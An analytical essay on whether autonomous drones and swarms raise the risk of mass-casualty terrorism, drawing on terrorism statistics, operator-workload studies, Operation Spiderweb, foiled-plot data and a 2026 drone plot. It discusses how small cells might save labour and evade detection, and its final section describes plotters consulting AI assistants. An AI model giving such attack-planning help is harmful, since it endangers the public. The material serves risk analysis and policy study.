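# How autonomous systems change the operational risk of mass-casualty terrorism

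## What the question asks and how the argument runs

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out tasks such as driving, navigating or choosing a target without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis and military drones that can find their own way to a target. Since the late 2010s, researchers in security and artificial intelligence have asked how these machines will change terrorism once they are cheap and common.

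A group that wants to kill many people in a crowded place needs people to scout, drive, carry weapons and sometimes die. It has to find them, trust them and keep them quiet for weeks or months, and any one of them may lose heart or talk to the police. If machines took over some of those jobs, would such attacks happen more often? Would the police hear of fewer of them in advance? Would more people die? The answers can differ, since attacks might become more frequent but less deadly, or stay rare but become much deadlier.

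### Terms

A mass-casualty attack is a terrorist attack that kills tens of people or more in one event. A catastrophic attack kills thousands or more; the usual example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. A "global catastrophe" kills millions. These thresholds are conventions, and others set them differently. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* reports that Risk Management Solutions, which models disasters for insurers, uses "macroterrorism" for attacks that can kill more than 100 people, injure 500, cost over a billion dollars or do massive symbolic damage.

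Unmanned machines differ in how much they decide for themselves. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines drones as unmanned aerial robots that may or may not make their own decisions, and notes that people still steered most robots at the time. A wedding photographer's camera drone is remote-controlled by someone on the ground throughout its flight. A survey drone that photographs a wheat field is pre-programmed. It follows a route somebody chose beforehand, and if a crane has since gone up in the way, the simplest models will fly into it. A driverless taxi is autonomous. The passenger gives a destination, and the software chooses the lane and responds to events nobody planned for, such as a cyclist in its path or a street closed by police. The boundaries blur in practice (a camera drone that steadies itself in the wind does a little of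 its own flying), but they matter for how much labour an operation needs. Remote control takes the operator out of danger but still requires his full attention, so flying ten machines at once generally takes ten pilots.

A swarm is several drones that share information and coordinate with each other. Search drones that divide a hillside among themselves, and divide it again when one drops out, are a swarm. A typical drone light show is not, even though hundreds of aircraft fly at once, because each follows its own stored path and a designer has done all the coordinating in advance. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that no team of people could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm during an attack. A large swarm therefore depends on autonomy in a way that a light show does not.

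### Measuring the risk

"Operational risk" means the expected harm from attacks. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), who wrote the RAND monograph, advised the US Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk as the consequences to expect in a year. They multiplied the probability that an attack occurs by the probability that it does damage if it occurs, and multiplied the result by the average damage when it does. The same product, in the wording of Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, is:

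*expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity*

The attempt rate is the number of attempts in a year, the success rate is the share of attempts that do damage, and severity is the average number of deaths per successful attempt. Multiplying the three gives deaths per year. Analysts have to decide when an attempt begins. Willis and colleagues counted an attempt as beginning when the attackers launch it. When the subject is detection, it is more convenient to count a plot that the police break up as a failed attempt, because police work then affects the success rate. Either convention gives the same total if applied consistently.

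An example with invented numbers shows where the formula is useful and where it misleads. Suppose a country has ten attempted attacks a year and one in five succeeds, which makes two successful attacks. Of every hundred successful attacks, 99 kill 40 people and one kills 2,040, so the average is 60 deaths and the country should expect 120 deaths a year. If a new technology then doubles the attempts and halves the average severity, the country has twenty attempts, four successes and an average of 30 deaths per success, and the expected toll is still 120.

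The average can halve in more than one way, however. Every attack might become half as deadly, so that ordinary attacks kill 20 people each and the one in a hundred that is far larger kills 1,020. Or ordinary attacks might shrink to 10 deaths each while the large one still kills 2,010. The average is 30 in both cases.

| | Attempts per year | Success rate | Average deaths per success | Expected deaths per year | Attacks killing more than 2,000 |
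|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 1 in 5 | 60 | 120 | one in 50 years |
| After, every attack half as deadly | 20 | 1 in 5 | 30 | 120 | none |
| After, only the ordinary attacks smaller | 20 | 1 in 5 | 30 | 120 | one in 25 years |

Someone who looked only at expected deaths would conclude that nothing had changed in either scenario, even though catastrophic attacks have disappeared in one and become twice as frequent in the other.

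This matters in practice because real terrorism has a long tail. *Danger Zone*, the West Point Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, recounts research by Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, who found that the sizes of attacks follow a power law. Small attacks are common and very large ones are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would predict. The pattern held for forty years through large changes in world politics. A decade of records can therefore easily contain no example of the event that matters most. RAND, citing the risk analyst Yacov Haimes, acknowledged that an expected value often misrepresents the risk of rare and extreme events. Its analysts used expected values anyway, partly for simplicity and partly because any estimate of the tail depends so heavily on assumptions. That seems a fair reason to keep the formula,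 provided it is paired with a separate question about catastrophic attacks.

The three factors also depend on one another, because attackers adapt. If guards make stadiums hard to attack, some plotters will give up, which lowers the attempt rate, and others will choose a hotel instead. A technology that makes attacks easier may also draw in beginners who could not have managed one before, so the success rate could fall even as the number of successful attacks rises. It is therefore not enough to show that a machine improves one factor for the attacker, because the risk depends on the product of all three.

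### Where terrorism kills

The *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, published by the think tank Institute for Economics & Peace (2026), counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2,944 attacks during 2025. Deaths fell 28 per cent from the year before. The report puts 98 per cent of the 2025 deaths in countries in conflict, defined as those with at least 25 battlefield deaths, and finds the same share for the nearly 159,000 deaths since 2007. Its 2025 figures are not fully consistent, because it also puts 1.1 per cent of deaths outside conflict areas, and its totals for wars (3,824) and minor conflicts (1,313) add up to 92 per cent of all deaths. On any of these counts, more than nine in ten deaths occurred in countries in conflict.

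The year's twenty deadliest attacks all took place in seven African countries: Burkina Faso, Niger, Nigeria, Mali, Benin, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The deadliest killed more than 120 soldiers at a military position in Burkina Faso. In the twentieth, attackers with blades killed at least 43 people in a Congolese church. All twenty were mass-casualty attacks as defined above, but none came close to being a catastrophic one. In most, bands of armed men overran a camp or a village. The Institute's descriptions mention a drone once, in an attack where it was used to watch a barracks before the attackers stormed it.

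Terrorist attacks killed 57 people in Western countries in 2025. More than half died in two attacks, the truck attack in New Orleans (14 dead) and the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney (15 dead). The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the past five years.

Figures from war zones therefore do not carry over directly to peaceful cities. The Institute offers two explanations for the link between conflict and terrorism: the state barely functions in many of these places, and insurgents use terrorism alongside ordinary military assaults. A non-state armed group (an organisation that uses violence for political ends and is not a government, whether or not a state supports it) may have hundreds of fighters in the Sahel and hold territory that police do not enter. It is not short of people in the way that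 two plotters in a European suburb are, and it has far less to fear from a suspicious neighbour, so a machine that saves labour and attracts little notice is worth less to it. But it can also train with weapons in the open and use them repeatedly, which the two plotters cannot. Many of its victims are also soldiers or police, who accounted for 643 of the year's 846 deaths in Burkina Faso. A drone attack on soldiers at an outpost is poor evidence of what the same drone would do at a concert, where nobody would shoot back but the attackers could not have practised beforehand.

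The Institute sorts deaths by country, so deaths from a bombing in a calm capital far from the fighting still count as deaths in a country in conflict. The low figures for peaceful countries are also unstable. Terrorists killed more than 500 people in those countries in 2016 and about 60 in 2025. Attacks there kill fewer people on average, 0.9 compared with 2.2 in countries in conflict, but the totals are so small that a single attack can greatly change a year's figures. Even a decade with few deaths would therefore not prove that autonomous systems pose no danger to peaceful cities.

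### The argument in five premises

Brundage and colleagues made an early and fairly complete case for concern in a wider survey of how people might misuse artificial intelligence. Their argument can be stated as five premises.

1. A shortage of willing, capable and trustworthy people limits mass-casualty attacks.
2. Autonomous systems can do some of the work that those people do.
3. When machines replace people, the attackers are less likely to be found out.
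4. Attacks of this kind can kill tens of people or more.
5. Defences do not cancel what the attackers gain.

The opening premise is about the number, skill and commitment of the people an attack needs. If terrorists are limited by a lack of people, anything that replaces people loosens that limit. If they instead lack explosives, or the wish to kill on that scale, a machine that drives itself does not remove the limit. It also matters which factor of the formula the shortage reduces. *Danger Zone* quotes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that groups attack more often as they grow in size and experience, but that the severity of their attacks depends on neither. If that is right, adding people or machines would mainly raise the attempt rate.

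The effect of replacing people with software depends on the software's properties. Brundage and colleagues called an AI system efficient if, once trained, it can complete a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete the task many more times. From these properties, and from the ease with which software spreads, they inferred that more people would be able to carry out a given attack, that they could do so more often, and that targets once not worth the effort would become worth it. They also expected a single person to be able to do more damage. A machine that performs a difficult task may allow a novice to do what once took an expert.

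Detection risk is the chance, and the consequences for the attackers, of being discovered before, during or after an attack. With fewer accomplices, fewer people can inform on the plot or make a careless phone call, and an attacker who stays away from the scene may never be identified. Brundage and colleagues added that someone who does not have to be present or look at the victims may be more willing to attack. That would raise the attempt rate even if the police caught as many plotters as before.

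The premise about killing power limits the argument to mass-casualty attacks. Machines might make small attacks and assassinations much easier without making mass-casualty attacks any easier, which would be a serious but different problem. Defences include police work, physical barriers, limits on what people can buy, and counter-drone systems, which detect, identify, track or stop drones. Brundage and colleagues expected the gap between attack and defence in the physical world to grow in the near term. They argued that defensive equipment is expensive and protects only the places that have it, whereas the hardware and software for attacks were becoming available everywhere. They considered technology that existed in 2018 or was plausible within five years, so there is now a record of much of the period they had in mind.

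The argument depends on some premises more than others. It mostly fails if there is no shortage of people, or if machines cannot relieve that shortage. The claim about detection strengthens the argument but is not essential, because attacks could become easier to mount, and therefore more common, even if the police found out about them as often as before. The claim about defences is a matter of degree, since a defence that stops half of the additional attacks leaves half of the increase in place.

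People conclude from the five premises together that autonomous systems raise the operational risk of mass-casualty terrorism compared with a world without them. They give no figure for the increase, and a large proportional rise from a very low level could still leave most cities very safe. Some also draw a stronger conclusion, that autonomous systems make catastrophic attacks more likely. This requires a stronger premise about killing power, with deaths in the thousands instead of the tens, and requires defences to fail against an attack of that size.

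## Labour: which people a machine can replace

A mass-casualty attack needs several kinds of work, and a machine that takes over one kind may add to another. Someone usually has to go where he is likely to die or be arrested. Someone has to operate the weapon, whether that means driving, shooting or flying a drone. Technical specialists build, adapt and test equipment. Organisers recruit the others, find money, rent rooms and keep everyone to a plan. A lone attacker has to fill all four roles himself. An attack's labour requirement is the number, skill and commitment of the people it needs.

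### The four roles

Unmanned machines most clearly replace people who expect to die or be caught. Zachary Kallenborn and John P. Sullivan, who study drone warfare and terrorism, write in HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* that unmanned vehicles permit "suicide attacks without the suicide", so groups whose members would never give their lives might adopt the tactic. This does not require autonomy, however, because remote control already takes the pilot out of danger.

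Replacing a suicide bomber with a remote-controlled drone does not reduce the number of people needed, because a pilot must take over the bomber's job of guiding the bomb. It does reduce the commitment required, since people willing to fly a drone and go home are presumably easier to find than people willing to die.

Autonomy reduces the need for operators, because a machine that steers itself needs at most a supervisor, and one supervisor can watch several machines. It increases the need for technical specialists, because someone has to make the system work and repair it when it fails. Organisers have fewer recruits to manage but more equipment to buy, store, move and maintain. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025) points out that machines do not lose their nerve or talk an accomplice out of the plan.

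How much autonomous systems help attackers depends on what the attackers lack. A lone attacker who is ready to die in a stabbing has little need for a drone that would keep him out of danger, and he often lacks the technical skill to use an autonomous one. An insurgent group with hundreds of fighters already has enough people. The most obvious beneficiary is a small group with technical ability whose members do not want to die and cannot safely recruit. It is hard to say how common such groups are.

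### How many drones one person can run

Buying many drones is much easier than flying them. *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) notes that most terrorist cells have only a handful of attackers, too few to fly fifty drones by hand. It puts the limit at about four drones per pilot, beyond which the ability to achieve the mission "plummets". It cites *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) for that figure.

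The experiment behind the citation did not actually measure a drop after the fourth drone. Cummings and Mitchell gave every one of their twelve participants four simulated aircraft and never varied the number. What they studied was how long the aircraft had to wait for a human decision. They started from an existing formula for a person's capacity, known as "fan-out":

*drones per person = (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1*

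Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention. While it flies, its supervisor can attend to nine others, so the formula gives ten drones. Cummings and Mitchell objected that people are never this efficient. A drone may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it needs him. They added this waiting time to the time each drone needs. If each drone in the example waits two minutes for its minute of attention, the supervisor can handle only four drones (nine divided by three, plus one).

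In the paper's data, waiting times cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting occurred because participants failed to notice a problem, which accounted for 63 per cent of it in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. More help was not always better. When one version of the software warned participants of busy periods ahead, they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed what was happening at the time. Even the most automated version, in which the computer acted unless the person objected, lost 36 per cent of its predicted capacity. Only three people used each version, and the paper advises caution in applying the results elsewhere. Four is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for 2008, but not a firm threshold.

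Newer research mostly gives higher numbers. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots could supervise at least four aircraft, even in complex situations. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a headset that showed the drones above a miniature model of the site. The pilots kept a good grasp of the situation with five to ten drones, but with larger fleets, of up to fifteen, they increasingly just reacted to alarms.

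The most striking result comes from a field exercise that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran at an army training town in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their own question with a plain yes. One commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, directed a mixture of flying and ground robots, typically 80 to 90 real ones along with dozens of simulated ones. The researchers estimated the commander's mental workload every few seconds and classed only 3.2 per cent of some 12,000 estimates as overload. (They could not track the commanders' eyes under the headset, so they took the visual part of the workload from a model.)

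Coordination software made this possible. The robots planned their own routes, the system could choose which robots did a job, and the commander mostly dealt with groups. In the formula, this means that each drone can be left alone for longer and that a minute of attention covers a whole group. Fifty drones in five groups can then take about as much attention as five separate drones.

Current rules and practice are far more conservative. US civil rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, and DARPA described at least one operator per aircraft as the military norm in 2019, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper that includes a system for supervising teams of aircraft. For fifty drones in the air at once, the different ratios give very different crews:

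| Drones per person | Basis for the ratio | People needed to run fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civil rule and military norm reported in *GURU* | 50 |
| 4 | Rule of thumb used by Kallenborn and colleagues | 13 |
| 5 to 10 | Simulated inspections by Xu and colleagues | 5 to 10 |
| About 100 | Field exercise described by Adams and colleagues | 1 |

The last row needs the most careful interpretation. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since it began in 2017. Other team members laid out the robots, ran the computer that passed on the orders, watched for accidents and changed batteries. One person could command the swarm, but keeping it running took a crew, and most of the crew's work grows with the number of machines.

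The ratios also come from different tasks, so they do not form a steady upward trend. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska et al., 2026) describes a universal limit on how many drones one person can supervise as impractical, because the number varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. In its experiments, 34 volunteers watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms and reported the colour of a drone that had vanished. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next. Someone who copes with a steady number may therefore do worse when the number suddenly changes, though according to the paper, software could do most of this monitoring in practice.

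### Who would want many drones

The number of drones one person can run matters only if terrorists want to use many of them. *A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) assessed the threat of multi-drone attacks as a product of motives and capabilities. With few cases to study, it drew on earlier research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, air power and unconventional weapons.

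They list several motives for using armed swarms, including the potential for mass casualties (some analysts class the swarms as weapons of mass destruction), less danger to the attackers, precision, weak countermeasures and publicity. The drawbacks they list are the considerable capabilities such an attack demands, a steep learning curve and the risk of failure. In the shorter *Swarming Terror*, they add that affordable drones carry little and ask why a group would use them when it could load a truck with explosives, as the Oklahoma City bombers did.

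That comparison is a serious problem for the argument from labour. A truck needs one driver, whereas fifty drones have to be coordinated with one another. Using many drones makes sense when a truck cannot reach the target, when the attackers want to hit particular people, or when spectacle is part of the purpose. For a small group that only wants to kill as many people as possible, drones often take more work.

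Kallenborn and colleagues expect jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants to be the most likely to attack with many drones, because the Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis have all used single drones already. They say a group could develop the capability, receive it from a state, steal it or obtain it through a cyber attack. All four of the organisations they name have at some time held territory and commanded large numbers of fighters. If they are right about the users, the first attacks with many drones will come from organisations that already have plenty of people, and small cells, which would save the most labour, will follow later, if at all.

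### Operation Spiderweb: labour saved or labour moved

In the best-documented covert attack with many small drones, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks deep inside Russia against bombers and other aircraft at military airfields. This was a wartime operation against military targets, not terrorism, but it gives some idea of the labour such an attack can take.

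Operation Spiderweb needed many skilled pilots. In *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), his address on the evening of the operation, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that it had used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators". This most naturally means roughly one pilot per drone, though he gave no exact count. According to *Op Spiderweb*, Forces News' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, the pilots were among Ukraine's best and had trained for months, flying all day to build endurance.

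Preparation on the ground took much longer, more than eighteen months. The Security Service of Ukraine says in *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* that its agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, rented offices and warehouses, bought five trucks and hired drivers. Forces News reports that a married couple living in the city did much of this, after the service had vetted them with a lie detector, and that officers secretly checked every driver for links to Russian intelligence. RBC-Ukraine reports that the agents also did what the service's head, Vasyl Maliuk, called very narrowly specialised technical work, which they had to learn over video calls. Maliuk said in Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025) that each operative knew only his own part. Somebody above them therefore had to coordinate the work.

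The president ordered the operation and Maliuk, the head of the service, led it in person, according to the service's later statement, *June 1, 2025*. Even with this level of state support, it nearly failed. One driver discovered the drones and telephoned his employer, who reassured him with a cover story that Maliuk had helped to devise. Another driver died when his cargo caught fire and exploded. *Operation Spiderweb*, an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, lists five target airbases and reports that the strike on one of them failed because munitions exploded on the way. Ukraine says it destroyed 41 aircraft, while Kallenborn and Sullivan cite an American estimate of 20 damaged, including 10 destroyed.

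The labour saved by the drones is best judged against a commando raid on the same airfields. By that comparison, they removed the need for raiders, who would probably not have come back. The Ukrainian agents had left Russia before the attack began, but some of the danger fell on hired drivers who did not know what they were carrying. Other roles grew. Pilots replaced the raiders, roughly one for each drone, and the operation also needed engineers, handlers and a transport business. It moved labour away from danger and into skilled and clandestine work, and quite possibly increased the total.

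Spiderweb is weaker evidence about autonomy, because people flew the drones. The Strategist reports that guidance software kept drones on target after they lost contact with their pilots, so autonomy was a backup. With more autonomy, twelve supervisors handling ten drones each could have replaced the 117 pilots, but they would still have needed the company, the agents and the year and a half of preparation.

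Using the operation as a guide would also overestimate what a simpler attack requires. Its planners had to smuggle equipment into an enemy country at war and reach guarded bases thousands of kilometres apart, and terrorists attacking a nearby public place would face neither problem. Kallenborn and Sullivan judge that a non-state group would find an attack as complex as Spiderweb "quite difficult", but warn that such groups are increasingly able to launch drones in large numbers.

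Skilled operators can be scarce even for a government. Ukraine makes about a thousand interceptor drones a day, and Zelenskyy admitted that the drones now outnumber the people who can operate them (UNN, *Ukraine produces a thousand interceptor drones per day*). If a wartime country with many experienced pilots runs short of operators before it runs short of drones, software that replaces operators removes a real constraint.

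### Scarce engineers and finished products

The main objection to the labour argument is that autonomy replaces common labour with a need for rare talent. Many people can learn to fly a drone, but far fewer can make fifty work together. Kallenborn and colleagues stress that such integrated systems require skills well beyond those needed for ordinary drones. The DARPA exercise supports this point. Its robots were inexpensive commercial models, but a team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, with a university and a software firm, had worked on the system for four years. The Islamic State, which at the time governed territory and could recruit from many countries, announced a whole unit for engineering drones. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Miniature Menace*, turning commercial models into weapons was still expensive and required knowledge and resources.

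Those who worry more about autonomy reply that engineers have to solve a problem only once, after which everyone else can buy the solution. This has already happened with flying. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* notes that commercial drones typically require no training to fly. This is because manufacturers have built much of the pilot's skill into the machine. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) finds that lone actors and small cells are increasingly trying to use drones, helped by easy purchase and by instructions that terrorist groups circulate. Products that let one person run a whole fleet have legitimate uses, such as building inspections and disaster relief, so companies have a commercial reason to make them simple. States can also share the technology they develop, and *A Plague on the Horizon*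 (Kallenborn, 2024) points to Iran's help for allies such as Hezbollah.

The reply is convincing about flying but less so about the rest of the work. A drone designed to inspect bridges is not sold as a weapon, so the attackers would still have to make it one, though they might get some of the missing expertise from an AI system. The fact that a beginner can fly one drone alone is also little evidence of how he would manage with thirty.

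The two sides are partly talking about different groups, because the labour autonomy saves depends on how many drones a group flies. More drones require more pilots, whereas software takes about as much work to write for ten drones as for a hundred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group needs either one pilot for every four drones or three engineers whose software lets a single supervisor run them all. For eight drones, it needs two pilots or four people with rarer skills. For fifty, it needs thirteen pilots or the same four people. Both options require four people at sixteen drones, though a group planning a long campaign could spread the engineers' work over many attacks.

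As long as attackers have to do the engineering themselves, autonomy mainly helps large organisations and those backed by a government. Small cells would gain once they can buy fleet software and use it without understanding it. Attackers would then no longer need the three engineers, and even the group with eight drones would need one person instead of two.

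## Detection: whether fewer people means fewer warnings

Each person involved in a plot could expose it. A member may lose heart and report it, may be working for the police, or may keep messages on a phone that an officer later opens. His parents, flatmates and employer may also notice something, and they have no loyalty to the plot. If software lets two people do the work of ten, most of these possible sources of warning are gone.

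### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance, *p*, of exposing a plot before the attack, and that what one does has no bearing on what the others do. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and the plot stays secret only if all of them keep it:

*chance that the plot stays secret = (1 − p)^n*

With an invented *p* of 0.1, ten people stay secret 35 per cent of the time and two people 81 per cent.

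However, the machines can also expose a plot. Somebody has to buy, store and test them, and a seller, a neighbour or an accident can attract attention. If *m* is the chance that the machines expose the plot, two people using them stay secret with probability 0.81 × (1 − *m*). On these numbers, the two are more likely to stay secret than the ten as long as *m* is below about 0.57, so they would keep that advantage even if the machines exposed half of all plots.

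That wide margin depends on the assumption that people leak independently. In reality, some groups consist of careful people who chose each other well, while in others nobody is discreet. In the extreme case, every member of one group in ten would leak and nobody in the other nine groups would. Each person's chance of leaking is still 0.1, but a group of ten now stays secret 90 per cent of the time, as often as a pair, so having fewer members does not reduce the risk of a leak.

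The risk of exposure also grows the longer preparations take. If 0.1 is each person's risk over a few months, two people who need five times as long as ten people are just as likely to be exposed. The Ukrainian agents behind Operation Spiderweb needed more than eighteen months to prepare.

| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Ten people stay secret | Two people stay secret | Risk the machines can add before the pair loses its advantage |
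|---|---|---|---|
| Each person leaks independently, 10 per cent | 35% | 81% | 57% |
| Half of groups are careful (2 per cent each), half careless (18 per cent each) | 48% | 82% | 42% |
| Either everyone in a group leaks or nobody does | 90% | 90% | none |
| Independent leaks, but the pair takes five times as long | 35% | 35% | none |

If plots come to light mainly through messages between members, small groups have a larger advantage in avoiding detection than the table suggests. The number of pairs then matters more than the number of people, and ten people form 45 pairs while two form only one.

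### What happened to real plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, excluding war zones and minor attacks on property. The authorities or the public stopped 68 of them beforehand. The other 18 reached execution, which the researchers defined as attempting the attack, even if the bomb failed to explode. The figures are therefore a better measure of whether plots stayed secret than of how much harm they did.

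Nearly 30 per cent of the 35 plots by people acting alone reached execution, compared with 16 per cent of plots by groups. The rate was 11 per cent for small groups and 20 per cent for large organisations, mostly al-Qaeda and its allies, although small teams with a good deal of independence carried out most of those organisations' attacks.

Plots with fewer people do produce fewer warnings, but the effect is much weaker than the formula predicts. If one person has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the attempt, a group of three such people, each leaking independently, should have less than a 3 per cent chance. Small groups reached it about four times as often as that, although only three small-group plots were executed, and people who plot alone may differ from those who join groups. About 70 per cent of the lone plotters failed to reach the attempt, even though they had no accomplices who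 could betray them.

In *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson (2017) studied 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. Two-thirds had a single intended attacker, but true lone wolves, who had no direct outside guidance and never met anyone they took to be like-minded, accounted for only 14 per cent. Most of the solitary attackers had evidently been in touch with someone, often someone working for the government. Surveillance was the main reason for failure in 36 per cent of the foiled plots, and an informant was in 29 per cent. Of the lone wolves and possible lone wolves, 63 per cent had at least some success, whereas the authorities or the public wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of all the plots.

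The number of contacts therefore seems to matter more for detection than the number of attackers. Replacing a driver with a machine removes one attacker, but the remaining plotter still asks a stranger online for a weapon.

The same data give a rough estimate of how often acquiring or testing equipment exposes a plot. Crenshaw and colleagues could tell when 114 of the plots were discovered. Sixty-one were discovered while the plotters were still talking about what they intended. Of the other 53, 14 (about a quarter) were discovered while the plotters were acquiring weapons or practising. That is well under 57 per cent. If the same rate applied to drones, buying and testing them would greatly reduce the advantage of a small crew but not cancel it, under the formula's assumptions. However, the plots were mostly bombings and armed assaults. A drone is easier to buy than a bomb but harder to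 test quietly, so the true figure for drones could be higher or lower.

Bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones. This fits the idea that complicated weapons create more chances of discovery, but the comparison is less reliable because undercover officers supplied inert weapons in some cases.

### Who gives the warning

Strom and colleagues also traced the first clue in each of their 68 foiled plots. Members of the public supplied it in 20 cases, federal law enforcement in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence work in 13. In a dozen cases somebody reported a specific plot, and in another dozen the plotters had unknowingly asked an undercover agent or informant for help. Police found nearly one plot in five while investigating what looked like ordinary crime. Only one came to light because somebody reported possible surveillance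 of a target. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, similarly concluded that most plots are stopped by precise information about particular people, usually from domestic police and security work, and only rarely by analysts connecting faint clues.

Relatives and acquaintances matter even more in a wider set of cases. A RAND article excerpted by Giving Compass describes 640 plots from 1995 to 2020 to attack four or more people in a public place. More than half failed before anyone was hurt, two-thirds of those because of a tip from the public. The Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* explains that the research covered personal as well as ideological motives, so it includes many would-be attackers no intelligence agency was watching. Among the jihadist plots, which the FBI watched closely, tips from the community or family were the main reason for only 17 per cent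 of the failures. A small cell with an unfamiliar cause and a few drones would probably resemble the unwatched attackers more than the jihadists, and the police would depend on somebody close to it noticing and reporting it.

All these studies rely mainly on public information, so they miss plots that intelligence agencies stopped quietly and plots that people abandoned. The chance of exposure also changes with how much effort goes into finding plots. In *Terrorist Plots Against the United States*, Strom, Hollywood and Pope (2016) examined 150 cases from 1995 to 2012 and found that the United States stopped a larger share after September 2001 than in the six years before.

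### The plot against the White House fight

A June 2026 case allegedly combined drones with a large group. On 14 June the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts promoter, staged a show on the South Lawn of the White House. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* alleges that the conspirators planned to use drones carrying explosives to force an evacuation of the show and then shoot prominent people as the crowd fled. The Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026) lists charges of conspiring to commit murder and to support terrorists. According to NDTV's *Gonna Be A F\*\*\*ing Bloodbath*, all the accused have pleaded not guilty.

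It is unclear how close the group came to an attack. AP's *Authorities say they’ve disrupted planned drone, gun attack on White House* notes that the first charging documents do not report that any drones rigged with explosives were found. Several of those questioned said they had not intended to commit violence themselves.

The group planned to use drones, but its main chat still had about 19 members, according to Lybrand, Rabinowitz and Iyer's *19-year-old would-be attacker of UFC event sought to use drones* (2026). Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026) relays a Fox News figure of up to 23. One message quoted in the court papers called for 15 people in five teams of three, each with one drone operator. Others were to drive, find supplies or spread the word on social media.

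The warning came from a mother in Ohio, who called the local police on 10 June about her 19-year-old son. He had been buying guns and talking to radicals online, and she had seen him looking up places near the White House. His father told officers about body armour, ammunition and a planned trip. WYSU's *Ohio mom tipped off law enforcement to alleged UFC fight attack plot* (2026) reports that the son had spent about $3,000 of his graduation money on the guns and gear. The published accounts do not include drones among the things that worried his parents.

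That one call exposed people in six states. One of the alleged leaders had told the group that he would divide up the chats so that nobody had the full picture, and the son told police he had never met the others and did not know their names. But investigators had his phone, and the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* describes how they used phone data and online messages to identify further suspects. Any estimate of *p* from this case should therefore count the eight defendants as one leak.

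Police nearly received a second warning the same day. NDTV, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that a California man's family found him gone and decided to tell the police, then changed their minds. He had set off for Washington but turned back when his car broke down. He denies any part in the plot and says he was going to protest. The RAND article notes that relatives often stay silent, and that people are much more likely to talk to a potential attacker themselves, or do nothing, than to report him.

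If the drones had needed no operators, the plot would have had ten places to fill instead of fifteen, and in the invented example the chance of secrecy would have risen from 21 to 35 per cent. But the young man in Ohio was allegedly going to drive to the meeting point with guns, not operate a drone, so his mother would have had just as much reason to call. To remove that risk, the plotters would have had to give up the gunmen too and plan a different attack.

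The defendants may not have wanted a smaller group anyway. One allegedly wrote, "If we pull this off correctly we'll raise an army." People who hope to start an uprising recruit because they want followers, whom machines cannot replace. The argument about detection applies better to plotters who are content to remain a small group, and those plotters are also the least likely to appear in court records before an attack.

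### Advice from an AI assistant

Plotters need advice as well as labour, and asking another person for it is dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues argue that an AI assistant might be safer. A human mentor can answer follow-up questions and explain what went wrong, which a manual cannot, but each conversation could involve an informant or attract surveillance. An assistant can also adapt its answers, and the plotter does not have to contact anyone else. The researchers thought it a realistic possibility that this would raise the attempt rate in the near term, and likely that it would do so as the systems improve.

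People have already used AI while planning attacks. Kempkey and colleagues, citing research by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, list three American cases from 2025: the truck attack in New Orleans, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. They saw little evidence that AI had made the outcomes much worse than older methods would have. They also quote David Wells, who reviewed terrorist uses of AI for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology in September 2025 and found them "largely ad hoc and experimental", with no public case in which AI seemed to provide anything hard to get elsewhere.

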